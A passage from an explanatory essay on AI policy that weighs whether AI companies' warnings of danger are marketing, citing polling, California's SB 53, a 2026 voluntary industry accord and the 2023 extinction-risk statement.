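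Governments can avoid both errors by choosing measures that don't depend on a predicted date for AGI. CFG's *AI Preparedness* tested policies for Europe against five scenarios and kept twenty that performed well in all of them. This approach works best for cheap measures, since expensive ones are hard to justify if AI stalls.

### Are warnings of danger a form of marketing?

Some critics think developers warn about AI to advertise it. A company that says its model might threaten humanity is also saying the model is extremely powerful, which could impress investors, customers and job applicants. Talk of future catastrophe may also draw attention away from present harms. Critics also charge that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, and Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

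One objection to the view that AI companies' warnings are advertising is that warnings invite regulation, which companies usually try to avoid. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. On a separate question about pace, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Few industries would pay for advertising that had this effect on voters, though warnings that alarm voters can also attract investors.

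Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, a 2025 safety law, counts against the charge about small rivals. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens Anthropic more than it burdens a start-up. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is a better example for the critics. After months of public warnings, the companies agreed to police themselves, which burdens them much less than a law would.

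The warnings could be true whatever the companies' motives. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely, also signed it, as did many academics who had no AI models to sell. The signatures of Hinton and these academics are better evidence of sincere concern than the executives' signatures, but whether the concern is justified depends on what AI systems can do.
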